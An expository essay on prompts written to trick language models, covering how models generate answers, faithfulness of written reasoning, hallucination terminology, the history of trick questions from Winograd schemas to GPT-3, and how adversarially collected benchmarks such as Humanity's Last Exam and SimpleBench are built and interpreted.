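# Prompts Written to Stump Language Models, and How to Tell Reasoning from Confident Invention

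## What a stumping prompt is and what it is meant to show

A stumping prompt is a question someone writes hoping that a language model will answer it wrongly. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Most stumping prompts are short, and their writers think they are easy. One asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get the car washed. Another, much older than chatbots, asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that people and language models alike may confidently answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

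People write stumping prompts for amusement, to find out how far they can trust a model, and to argue about whether models reason at all (a dispute that depends partly on what "reason" means). They usually take a wrong answer to show that the model lacks an ability, and a right answer to show that it really has one. But it is easy to draw this inference too quickly, since people who can certainly reason also get the Moses question wrong. Anyone drawing it also needs to know how the model produced the answer, who judged it wrong, and what kind of fault it has.

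### How a model arrives at an answer

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the question it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

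S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board in each interval. Whatever the person needs for the next interval has to be on the board.

Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Raising a setting called temperature makes the answers vary more and increases the risk of error, while low values hold the model to its most probable tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

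A single answer to a stumping prompt, right or wrong, is thin evidence of how often a model gets it right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. Someone who asks it five times, in fresh conversations, has an 83% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). A screenshot of that wrong answer looks the same as a screenshot from a model that fails every time.

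Many models also write out some working, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler who has 16 balls, half of which are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model writes 16 / 2 = 8, then 8 / 2 = 4, and answers that there are four blue golf balls. A user can prompt a model to write out its working by showing it a few worked examples or by adding "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, do so without such prompting. In the whiteboard analogy, once the 8 is on the board, a later round only has to halve it.

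A test set is a collection of questions, called items, each with an answer key, which is the answer that counts as correct. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used the question "Which European country has fado as its national music?", and the key is Portugal. If a model answers in a full sentence, someone must decide whether the sentence matches the one-word key. Researchers with thousands of long answers to mark often use an automated judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers.

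It can be hard to decide whether two answers match. Farquhar and colleagues also asked a model when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The automatic comparison treated these as different in meaning, though the researchers thought the distinction was probably irrelevant. A failure on a test set may therefore come from the model, the answer key or the marking.

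### Four questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and it writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408". The total is right, but two of the steps are wrong, because 17 × 4 is 68 and 340 + 58 is 398. Whether this is a good answer depends on which of four questions is being asked, and arguments about stumping prompts often confuse them.

Is the answer correct? Yes. The key is 408, and a marker who looks only at the last number gives full credit.

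The written argument is not valid, because not every step follows from the ones before it. Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 is a sound plan, but the two products as written do not add up to 408.

Support concerns the individual claims, whereas validity concerned the links between them. A check confirms that 17 × 20 is 340 but shows that 17 × 4 is not 58. An arithmetic claim is supported by a calculation that anyone can redo, while a claim about a drug or a court case would need a source. The total of 408 is correct, but the working doesn't support it, so a reader who did not already know the product would have no reason to believe 408 over 398.

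A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the written argument produced the answer, even if the working is perfect. Two variants of the same answer illustrate this.

| What the model writes | Answer correct? | Argument valid? | Claims supported? | Did the argument produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340, 58, total 408 | Yes | No | 340 only | Open |
| 340, 58, total 398 | No | Yes | 340 only | Open |
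| 340, 68, total 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

The middle row adds correctly but uses a false product, so validity and support need separate questions. The working in the last row would satisfy a teacher, but a model could have reached 408 another way and written out the textbook method because it usually accompanies such sums.

The model could have reached the original answer in several ways. It may have computed 408 internally, without using the working it wrote down. It may have used the written method, with the random draw putting a 5 where a 6 was much more probable, and then recovered in a later round. Or, more strangely, it may have used the written steps in a way that a reader can't see from the text. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, which turn up in counting problems), each from the ones before. The program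 needs the first five numbers to reach 42, but nobody reading the list could tell how it calculates. A second version could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Every number would look wrong to a human reader, but the program would work just as well.

By the same logic, a model could use "58" to mean 68. We have no particular reason to suspect this in a small sum, but the written line does not rule it out. The line does make it unlikely that the model read its two products as written and added them correctly. To learn more, an investigator has to go beyond the single text, for instance by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

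There is some evidence that these properties can occur separately in real use. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and the settings of machine-learning programs. He scored separately whether their actions worked and whether their explanations matched the measurements. Where the model could observe little of what determined the outcome, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. Where it could observe a lot, the rate of successful actions was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both settings. Chacón Sartori's criteria are coherence, grounding in the facts, and a link between the explanation and the action it is supposed to explain, which are close to the four questions. The finding that either rate can be higher is more useful than the size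 of the gap. His combined estimate of 61 points has a 95% interval from 33 to 91 and rests on two technical domains, so it should not be applied to ordinary questions.

### Plausible and faithful

Readers tend to answer the fourth question by judging whether the working looks convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing two separate properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg largely made the case for evaluating them separately, and researchers still cite them for it, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

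They make the case with an imaginary system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones go with correct outputs. The highlights are useful and fairly plausible, but they contain no information about how the system decides.

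Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement can measure how plausible an explanation is but not how faithful it is, and this limit applies directly to stumping prompts. A person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Answer keys do not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer will describe bad reasoning. If a model had guessed 408, "I guessed" would be a faithful explanation, even though it gives no argument for the answer.

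They also thought it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the real process. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. This is a reason to read Levy and colleagues with some care, because in places they state flatly that a model's written reasoning is not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite found models leaving out factors that had influenced the answer, or disregarding details of their own working. These findings show that the written reasoning is an unreliable record, but not that it is never accurate.

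Plausible working may contain filler, which is fluent text that takes the place of an answer or a step in an argument but does not support the conclusion. "By the properties of multiplication, the result follows" would be filler if a model wrote it in place of the second product. Filler tokens are different. They are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, that a model emits while computing and that are not presented as an argument. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to use the dots on problems that the same models could not solve when they had to answer at once. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from the dots, but in *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that some large recent models do benefit.

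### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

Writers on language models have three common words for a fluent answer that lacks support, and the words pick out different faults.

"Hallucination" is the broadest term. Wang and colleagues define it as a response that seems coherent and plausible but is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts. In medicine the word means a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken, but a text model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch urged more care with the metaphor for this sort of reason in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023). De Boer and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody said, and prefer "confabulation" for errors in generated text.

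Patients who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with invented memories, which they usually believe. Doctors see this mostly in conditions that severely damage memory, such as dementia. Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for language model claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word similarly and mentions a common explanation, that training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

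The term "bullshit" comes from philosophy, where Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, defined it by the speaker's indifference to how things are. A liar has to attend to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and says whatever suits the purpose, so bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is objectionable because of how it was made. He also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about what they do not know.

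The sotorasib question shows how hallucination, confabulation and bullshit differ. The answer KRAS G12D is a hallucination because it is false, and a confabulation in the technical sense because the model may answer differently on the next attempt. If the model had learned G12D from a mistaken text and gave it every time, the answer would still be a hallucination, but neither Farquhar and colleagues nor de Boer and colleagues would call it a confabulation. A human speaker who named a target without caring whether it was right would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, even if the answer happened to be G12C, which is correct.

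Scholars disagree about whether a language model can be that speaker. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks and colleagues (2024), argues that it comes very close. The paper's reasons are that lying and hallucinating both require some concern for truth, and that the designers of these models built them to give the impression of describing the world accurately. It separates "hard" bullshit, which requires an active attempt to deceive the audience, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that a model with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and she notes that philosophers have proposed rival definitions, one of which is speaking without adequate evidence. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject lying, hallucinating and bullshitting as metaphors that do not help anyone understand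 the errors.

Pantsar and Fabry have a point if the words are supposed to explain why a model went wrong. But "confabulation" still works as a description of what is wrong with an answer, provided it means only a confident answer or explanation made up without support. This sense is wider than Farquhar's because it includes inventions that a model repeats identically every time and invented accounts of how the model reached an answer. It is also more practical than "bullshit", because a reader can use a reference book to check whether a claim has support, but not whether a model cares about the truth.

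## How people write prompts that stump models

People who write prompts to stump a model usually start by guessing a shortcut the model might use, a simple rule that gives the right answer to most questions without the work they seem to require. They then write a question for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They try it on the model, reword it if the model gets it right, and publish the transcript once the model gets it wrong.

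In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), the computer scientist Hector Levesque asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person thinks of short legs and high hedges and says no. A program could reach the same answer by searching its texts for crocodiles in steeplechases, finding none, and treating the lack of evidence as a no. Asking about a gazelle would catch such a program. Texts about gazelles in steeplechases are just as scarce, so it would again say no, but a gazelle could probably clear the jumps.

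Suppose a prompt writer tries the gazelle question on a model, and the model correctly says yes. The writer might then switch to a llama, bury the question in a longer story, or demand a one-word answer so that the model can't write out its reasoning. Each change is a reasonable experiment, but together they amount to a search for a failure, and readers of the published transcript usually see only the final attempt.

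Some writers pick a subject on which there is hardly any text to imitate, rather than targeting a particular shortcut. In *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3*, the writer had received a "wrong number" text, probably from a scammer, and wondered whether a bot had sent it. He replied by asking what food the sender would use to prop a book open, and why. Anyone who has handled food and books can come up with an answer, but stock phrases are not much help.

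### From Winograd schemas to GPT-3

Levesque had already formalized the search for such questions. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". In the first, "it" is the trophy, and in the second, "it" is the suitcase. Because only one word differs, a rule such as "choose the noun mentioned first" gets exactly one of the two right. To get both right for a good reason, a reader has to know that things only fit into containers larger than themselves. Two versions of a question that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes, are called a minimal pair.

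Good Winograd schemas are hard to write. Levesque and his colleagues warned against sentences like "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since a program can link racing cars with speed without understanding overtaking. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, but within a few years large language models were scoring above 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), co-written by Davis and Morgenstern, accepts that machines had beaten the test but argues that this did not mean they had acquired common sense.

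In 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected testers, which let amateurs question a language model in plain English. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text, so in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker began each session with a few sensible questions and answers, then added his own question. GPT-3 did well on ordinary trivia and correctly said that a giraffe has two eyes. It also said that Lacker's foot has two eyes and that the sun has one. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could carry on a normal conversation but could not object that a question was nonsense.

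The psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis reported their own tests that August in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They preferred short stories that posed a practical problem. In one, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. A person would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. In GPT-3's continuation, you remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw. In another story, someone with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's version, the person drinks it and dies.

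Marcus and Davis were unusually open about how they chose their examples. They designed the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game handled sensibly and kept no record of them. They published all the prompts they ran on GPT-3 itself, with the settings, and wrote that the collection was neither representative nor systematic. Their transcripts therefore show what GPT-3's errors looked like, but not how common they were.

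In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published nine exchanges that he and his colleague David Bender had had with GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He defended the absurd questions by arguing that most people ask things whose answers are already in public texts and then mistake retrieval for thought, so correct answers can mislead too.

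### Replies from people who got better answers

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who spent a week experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, argued that sampling from a model can show that knowledge is present but not that it is absent. When a model fails, the cause may be a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor settings. On this view, the question is whether any prompt works, so someone who tries only one learns little.

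*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022) reports that GPT-3 began rejecting questions like Hofstadter's when it had instructions to answer "yo be real" to any question that made no sense. With a similar instruction to reply "Nonsense", it rejected the questions about the Channel record and the bridge's trip across Egypt. Lacker's opening examples, by contrast, had all been sensible questions with direct answers, so a direct answer was the most likely continuation.

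These results count against Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no way to tell an absurd question from a real one, but they don't fully answer him. A model told that it can call a question nonsense may do so too often, so a proper test would also include strange but genuine questions. And an ordinary user, who would not have thought to add that instruction, would still have got a date for the bridge's journey.

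Gwern's principle also has the weakness that if any success counts, however many attempts it took, some successes will be luck. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing is right at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The principle is more convincing when the answer is hard to get right by chance, such as a correct explanation several sentences long.

When a later model correctly answers a question that stumped an earlier one, it can be hard to tell whether the model has improved generally or the developer has fixed that particular failure. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) described a retest of questions that GPT-3 had earlier failed, including some from Marcus and Davis. One asked about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had previously invented a different explanation on each attempt, involving corn, krill and North Korean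 mobile phones. In the retest, it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post's title raises the suspicion that OpenAI had been repairing known failures one at a time. A more innocent explanation is that in January 2022 OpenAI had switched its customers to versions of GPT-3 trained on human-written answers and human rankings, which could have improved many answers at once. Deciding between these explanations would require new questions of the same type, because both could account for better answers to the published ones.

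After ChatGPT appeared, a commenter on the reply to Hofstadter reported that it got his examples right. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* describes a change in his own views.

Much of this quarrel was about which results should count. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled email exchanges in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Both groups could be right about the transcripts. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know about its blunders, while its best results are more useful for forecasting what its successors will do.

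### The main tricks

Most stumping prompts rely on one of six tricks, though some combine them.

| Trick | Example | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salient cue against an unstated requirement | The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive there to wash my car? | Walk, since it is so close | Drive, since the car has to be there |
| A familiar puzzle with one fact changed | A surgeon, who is the boy's father, says "I can't operate, he's my son." Who is the surgeon? | The boy's mother | The boy's father |
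| An irrelevant detail | Ana buys 12 eggs on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. Four of Tuesday's eggs are brown. How many did she buy? | 17 | 21 |
| Letter counting | How many times does "r" occur in "strawberry"? | 2 | 3 |
| A false premise | When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt? | A date | It never was |
| Obscure expert knowledge | How many paired tendons does a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail support? | A confident guess | A number that few people besides bird anatomists know |

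The car wash question stumps models because it states the short distance but leaves the need for the car unstated. TechRider's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI* reported that only 11 of the 53 models tested got it right on the first try. The surgeon question relies on models' memory of a well-known riddle in which the father has died in a crash and the surgeon is the mother. A model that has seen the riddle many times may give the famous answer without accounting for the new wording. Researchers have since systematically altered puzzles in this way.

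When a model miscounts the letters in a word, the mistake mostly reflects how it takes in text and has less to do with reasoning than it seems. Models receive text as tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as two or three chunks rather than ten letters, and the model has to have learned how those chunks are spelled before it can count the letters. It could get around the problem by first writing the word out letter by letter.

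Questions with a false premise have no valid direct answer, so the only good response is to object to the premise. BullshitBench is a test set of such questions. Questions about obscure knowledge differ from the other kinds because nearly everyone fails them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the best-known collection, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. A wrong answer to the hummingbird question shows that the model lacks a fact, not that it lacks common sense, though the confidence of the guess may still be a fault.

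### Where the hand-written sets stand

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's makers wanted questions that people would find fairly easy but the models of the time would not. It has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The standard prompt gives the model a hint by telling it to pick "the most realistic answer".

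In SimpleBench's early results, humans averaged 83.7%, while the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Something in the questions was drawing it towards wrong options, which is what trick questions are designed to do.

By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% on SimpleBench. Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter that Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, against 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The browser company Tabbit copied the leaderboard on 8 September. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, but Tabbit warned that it could not recheck the figures. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page still puts people ahead of every tested model, but the highest model score it mentions is Claude Fable's 81.9%.

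The scores show that a set of questions written to stump models no longer separates the best models from ordinary people. The human participants missed about one in six of these supposedly easy questions. Fable 5.1 scored 2.9 points above the human average, but that lead is too small to show that models now beat people. The average comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each, and even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

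A newer set uses even easier questions and stricter scoring. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues presented 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, some with pictures, grouped in families of one original and three close variants. They chose originals that are easy to explain, straightforward to solve, and surprising when a leading model fails. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

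The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best as GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 92.4%. Much of the drop is to be expected, because a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from problems of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

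### Why one published failure is weak evidence

Even very good models, then, get a few easy questions in a hundred wrong, and a patient writer will find some of them. If a model errs on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it answers *n* independent prompts without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model errs on 5% of prompts, someone who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure to publish. The top five models on *Humanity's First Exam* have error rates of 2% to 4%, and at those rates the chance is still 64% to 87%.

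Among people who each try 50 prompts, about 92% will see at least one failure from a model that errs on 5% of prompts, and almost all will see one from a model that errs on half. Readers can therefore infer very little from a published failure about which kind of model produced it. If each tester had tried a single prompt and promised to report the result either way, a failure would have been ten times as likely with the worse model.

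The formula is only a guide, because attempts are rarely independent. Prompts that exploit the same shortcut tend to fail or succeed together, which makes at least one failure less likely than the formula implies. Rewording prompts makes a failure more likely, because writers learn from near misses. One person also doesn't have to make all 50 attempts. If 10,000 people each try one prompt on a model that errs once in a thousand, about ten will see a failure, and those are the transcripts people share.

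One failure is enough to refute a claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. To support anything about how often it does, a transcript needs some company:

- The number of prompts the writer tried, including those the model got right. Marcus and Davis admitted that they had lost this number, and most people who post transcripts never mention it.
- Repeated samples of the same prompt, each in a fresh conversation. A question that a model fails ten times out of ten has exposed something more stable than an unlucky draw.
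- The settings and the whole input, with any instructions or examples that came before the question. GPT-3's answers to nonsense depended heavily on these.
- The exact model and the date. "GPT-3" gave different answers in 2020 and 2022 under the same name.
- A human baseline, from people who saw the same wording and did not expect a trick.

Writers tend to leave out the human baseline because they think the answer is obvious, but people who already know an answer are poor judges of how obvious it is. In an old children's riddle, a red house is made of red bricks and a blue house is made of blue bricks, and the question is what a greenhouse is made of. Plenty of adults say green bricks, although they know that greenhouses are made of glass.

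### What informal testing does well

Casual probing is poor at measuring how often a model fails, but it is very good at finding failures that nobody had thought to measure. A test set can only contain questions that somebody has thought of asking. Thousands of curious people with no research plan try a wider range of questions, and a joke about a car wash can draw attention to a weakness that a set of school mathematics problems would miss.

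Open-ended questions also let a model make mistakes the tester didn't anticipate. If Marcus and Davis had offered four possible endings to the grape juice story, they probably wouldn't have thought to make one of them fatal. An informal tester can also follow up immediately, as Lacker did when he asked how many eyes a giraffe has and then how many his foot has, and can guess the cause of a mistake within minutes.

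In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invited the public to send in everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so that the exam would stay up to date as models improve. Google set a deadline of 15 December 2026.

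## Turning failed prompts into a test set

Google's request for everyday questions that models get wrong is an open version of a method usually called model-in-the-loop collection, which researchers have used since about 2020. They ask people to write questions, show each question to a model, and keep the ones it fails. This is useful because a test set barely distinguishes the best models when they score above 90% on it, while questions that current models fail leave room to measure improvement.

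### From a failed prompt to an item

The details vary between projects, but the procedure has five steps.

1. A writer submits a question with an answer key, and usually a worked solution.
2. One or more models attempt the question, and an automated judge compares their answers with the key.
3. If enough of the models fail, the question goes forward. If they succeed, the writer rewords it or gives up.
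4. Other people validate the question by checking that it is clear and that the key is right.
5. After release, auditors recheck the items, or a sample of them, and correct or remove the bad ones.

A question can get through the third step because it is hard, because random sampling happened to produce a wrong answer, or because ambiguous wording led the model to answer a different question from the one the writer intended. The answer key may also be wrong, so that a correct answer counts as a failure. The model's failure looks the same in all these cases, so the quality of the test set depends heavily on the last two steps.

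Early projects used crowdworkers and much weaker models. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues collected questions about whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowdworkers wrote them in three rounds, first against the model BERT-Large and then twice against the stronger RoBERTa-Large, which the researchers retrained between rounds on what the crowdworkers had written. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues similarly collected reading comprehension questions, with a separate set written against each of three models. In 2021, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues presented Dynabench, a platform where people could keep adding questions as models improved.

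None of this ensures that people find the questions easier than models do. The paper on AdvScore, a measure of how well a set of questions separates people from models, cut its own collection from 399 questions to 182.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam*, the set with the hummingbird question, applied the method to expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

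Before submitting a question, the writer had to test it on several leading models of the time. Questions with a picture went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If the question called for an exact answer, all the models had to fail. On a multiple-choice question, one model was allowed to answer correctly, since it might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by adding answer options.

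Writers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions beat the models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set. They hold back the private set to detect models that have memorised the public answers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In a first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer make it precise. Organisers and experienced reviewers then picked the final questions. But reviewers did not have to check a writer's whole solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is often too little time to verify an answer that requires graduate training and some specialised knowledge. In many cases the writer may have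 been the only person to work through the whole solution.

The organisers knew about this weakness and tried to address it after the release. Scale AI announced a bounty for finding major errors in the questions or answers. Students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of the questions, and the organisers worked with them and the original writers to resolve disagreements. The organisers also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those that were easy to look up.

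On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores were partly by design, because they had used the same models to help choose the questions. They attribute the few correct answers mostly to randomness in the models' output, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the set was public, scored 25.3%.

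In the first scores, models of early 2025 answered only a few per cent of the questions left after the organisers had removed those the models could answer. The scores therefore don't measure how well the models could answer expert questions in general. A physician or chemist could not have learned from them how often o1 would be right about an ordinary question in the field.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

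*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder filter that mathematicians tried that year. Forty-nine of them wrote 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. The organisers wanted questions that built on published research and had a single answer, such as a number or a formula, that nobody was likely to guess. One question was to find the number of permutations of size 20 that avoid two given patterns and have exactly 30 inversions.

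The writer entered a question and its answer, and five models tried it once each: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok (first version 4.20, later 4.3). The question could go forward only if at most three of them got it right. The writer then had to enter a full solution, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw during the evaluation. This step was meant to make the writer think through the derivation again, and in several cases it exposed a mistake.

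The organisers evaluated the collection in four stages.

| Stage (2026) | Models | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best model | Not solved in this or any earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May) | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 (May) | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 (June) | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 (September) | 7, in 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The stages differ in their models, the number of attempts and the tools the models could use, so the last column does not by itself show four months of progress in mathematics. The three models in the second stage had all taken part in the first. They solved 25 questions that no model had solved before, probably mainly because they had twenty attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13 questions with one attempt at each in the first stage and 44 with twenty. It solved 19 of those 44 in at most three of the twenty runs.

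Tools made a large difference too. The models could neither search the web nor run code in the first stage, but nearly all could do both in September. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter but only 68 in a run without one. That run also used a slightly lower effort setting, and the model often reached its token limit by repeating searches.

The September models may have had another advantage, because the questions, though not the answers, had been public since June, and papers containing some of the underlying results were appearing. Stump and colleagues expect future models to score better for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and think this may already have happened. So they treat the dated series of evaluations as their result, rather than any single score.

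Even so, new models account for part of the change. The best score on a single attempt rose from 44 to 91, and a code interpreter is unlikely to explain all of that. However, weaker models in the second stage had solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September. Even a very strong model with one attempt per question will sometimes miss a question that a weaker model solves when given twenty attempts.

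### How the filter affects comparisons between models

A test set made up of questions that model A failed puts A at a disadvantage, because those questions may be easier for other models. Model B may then score higher than A without being better in general. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by using 18 models as filters and then comparing the same 18 models on the remaining questions.

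Collecting new questions against 18 models would have been very expensive, so they filtered existing test sets with an algorithm called AFLite. It begins by using the filter model to turn each question into a list of numbers that summarises its content. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data to predict the answers from these numbers alone, and tests them on questions they have not seen. For question *i*, the algorithm computes

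predictability(*i*) = correct predictions for *i* / all predictions for *i*

and removes the question if this share reaches a set threshold. It repeats the process on the remaining questions until few more drop out. In effect, AFLite discards whatever a simple rule can answer with the help of the filter model's summaries. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers on separate data, so that the questions in the test set were only ever candidates for removal.

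The filtered sets were harder. Before filtering, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a large dataset for the same supports-or-contradicts task as *Adversarial NLI*. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

But the ranking of the models now depended on which of them had been used to filter the questions. A model usually fell several places on a set it had helped to filter, and it never rose. The order also changed among models that had not been used in the filtering. Some of this is less worrying because the models' scores lie close together once the easy questions are gone, so a handful of questions can reverse their order. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where the scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to score higher.

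The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. In the part of MNLI that Phang and colleagues used, five people had labelled each question, and the dataset's makers had accepted the majority label if at least three agreed. The stronger the filter model, the lower the average agreement on the questions it kept. These questions might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures don't show which. In any case, a comparison based on them uses the questions whose answer key is least certain.

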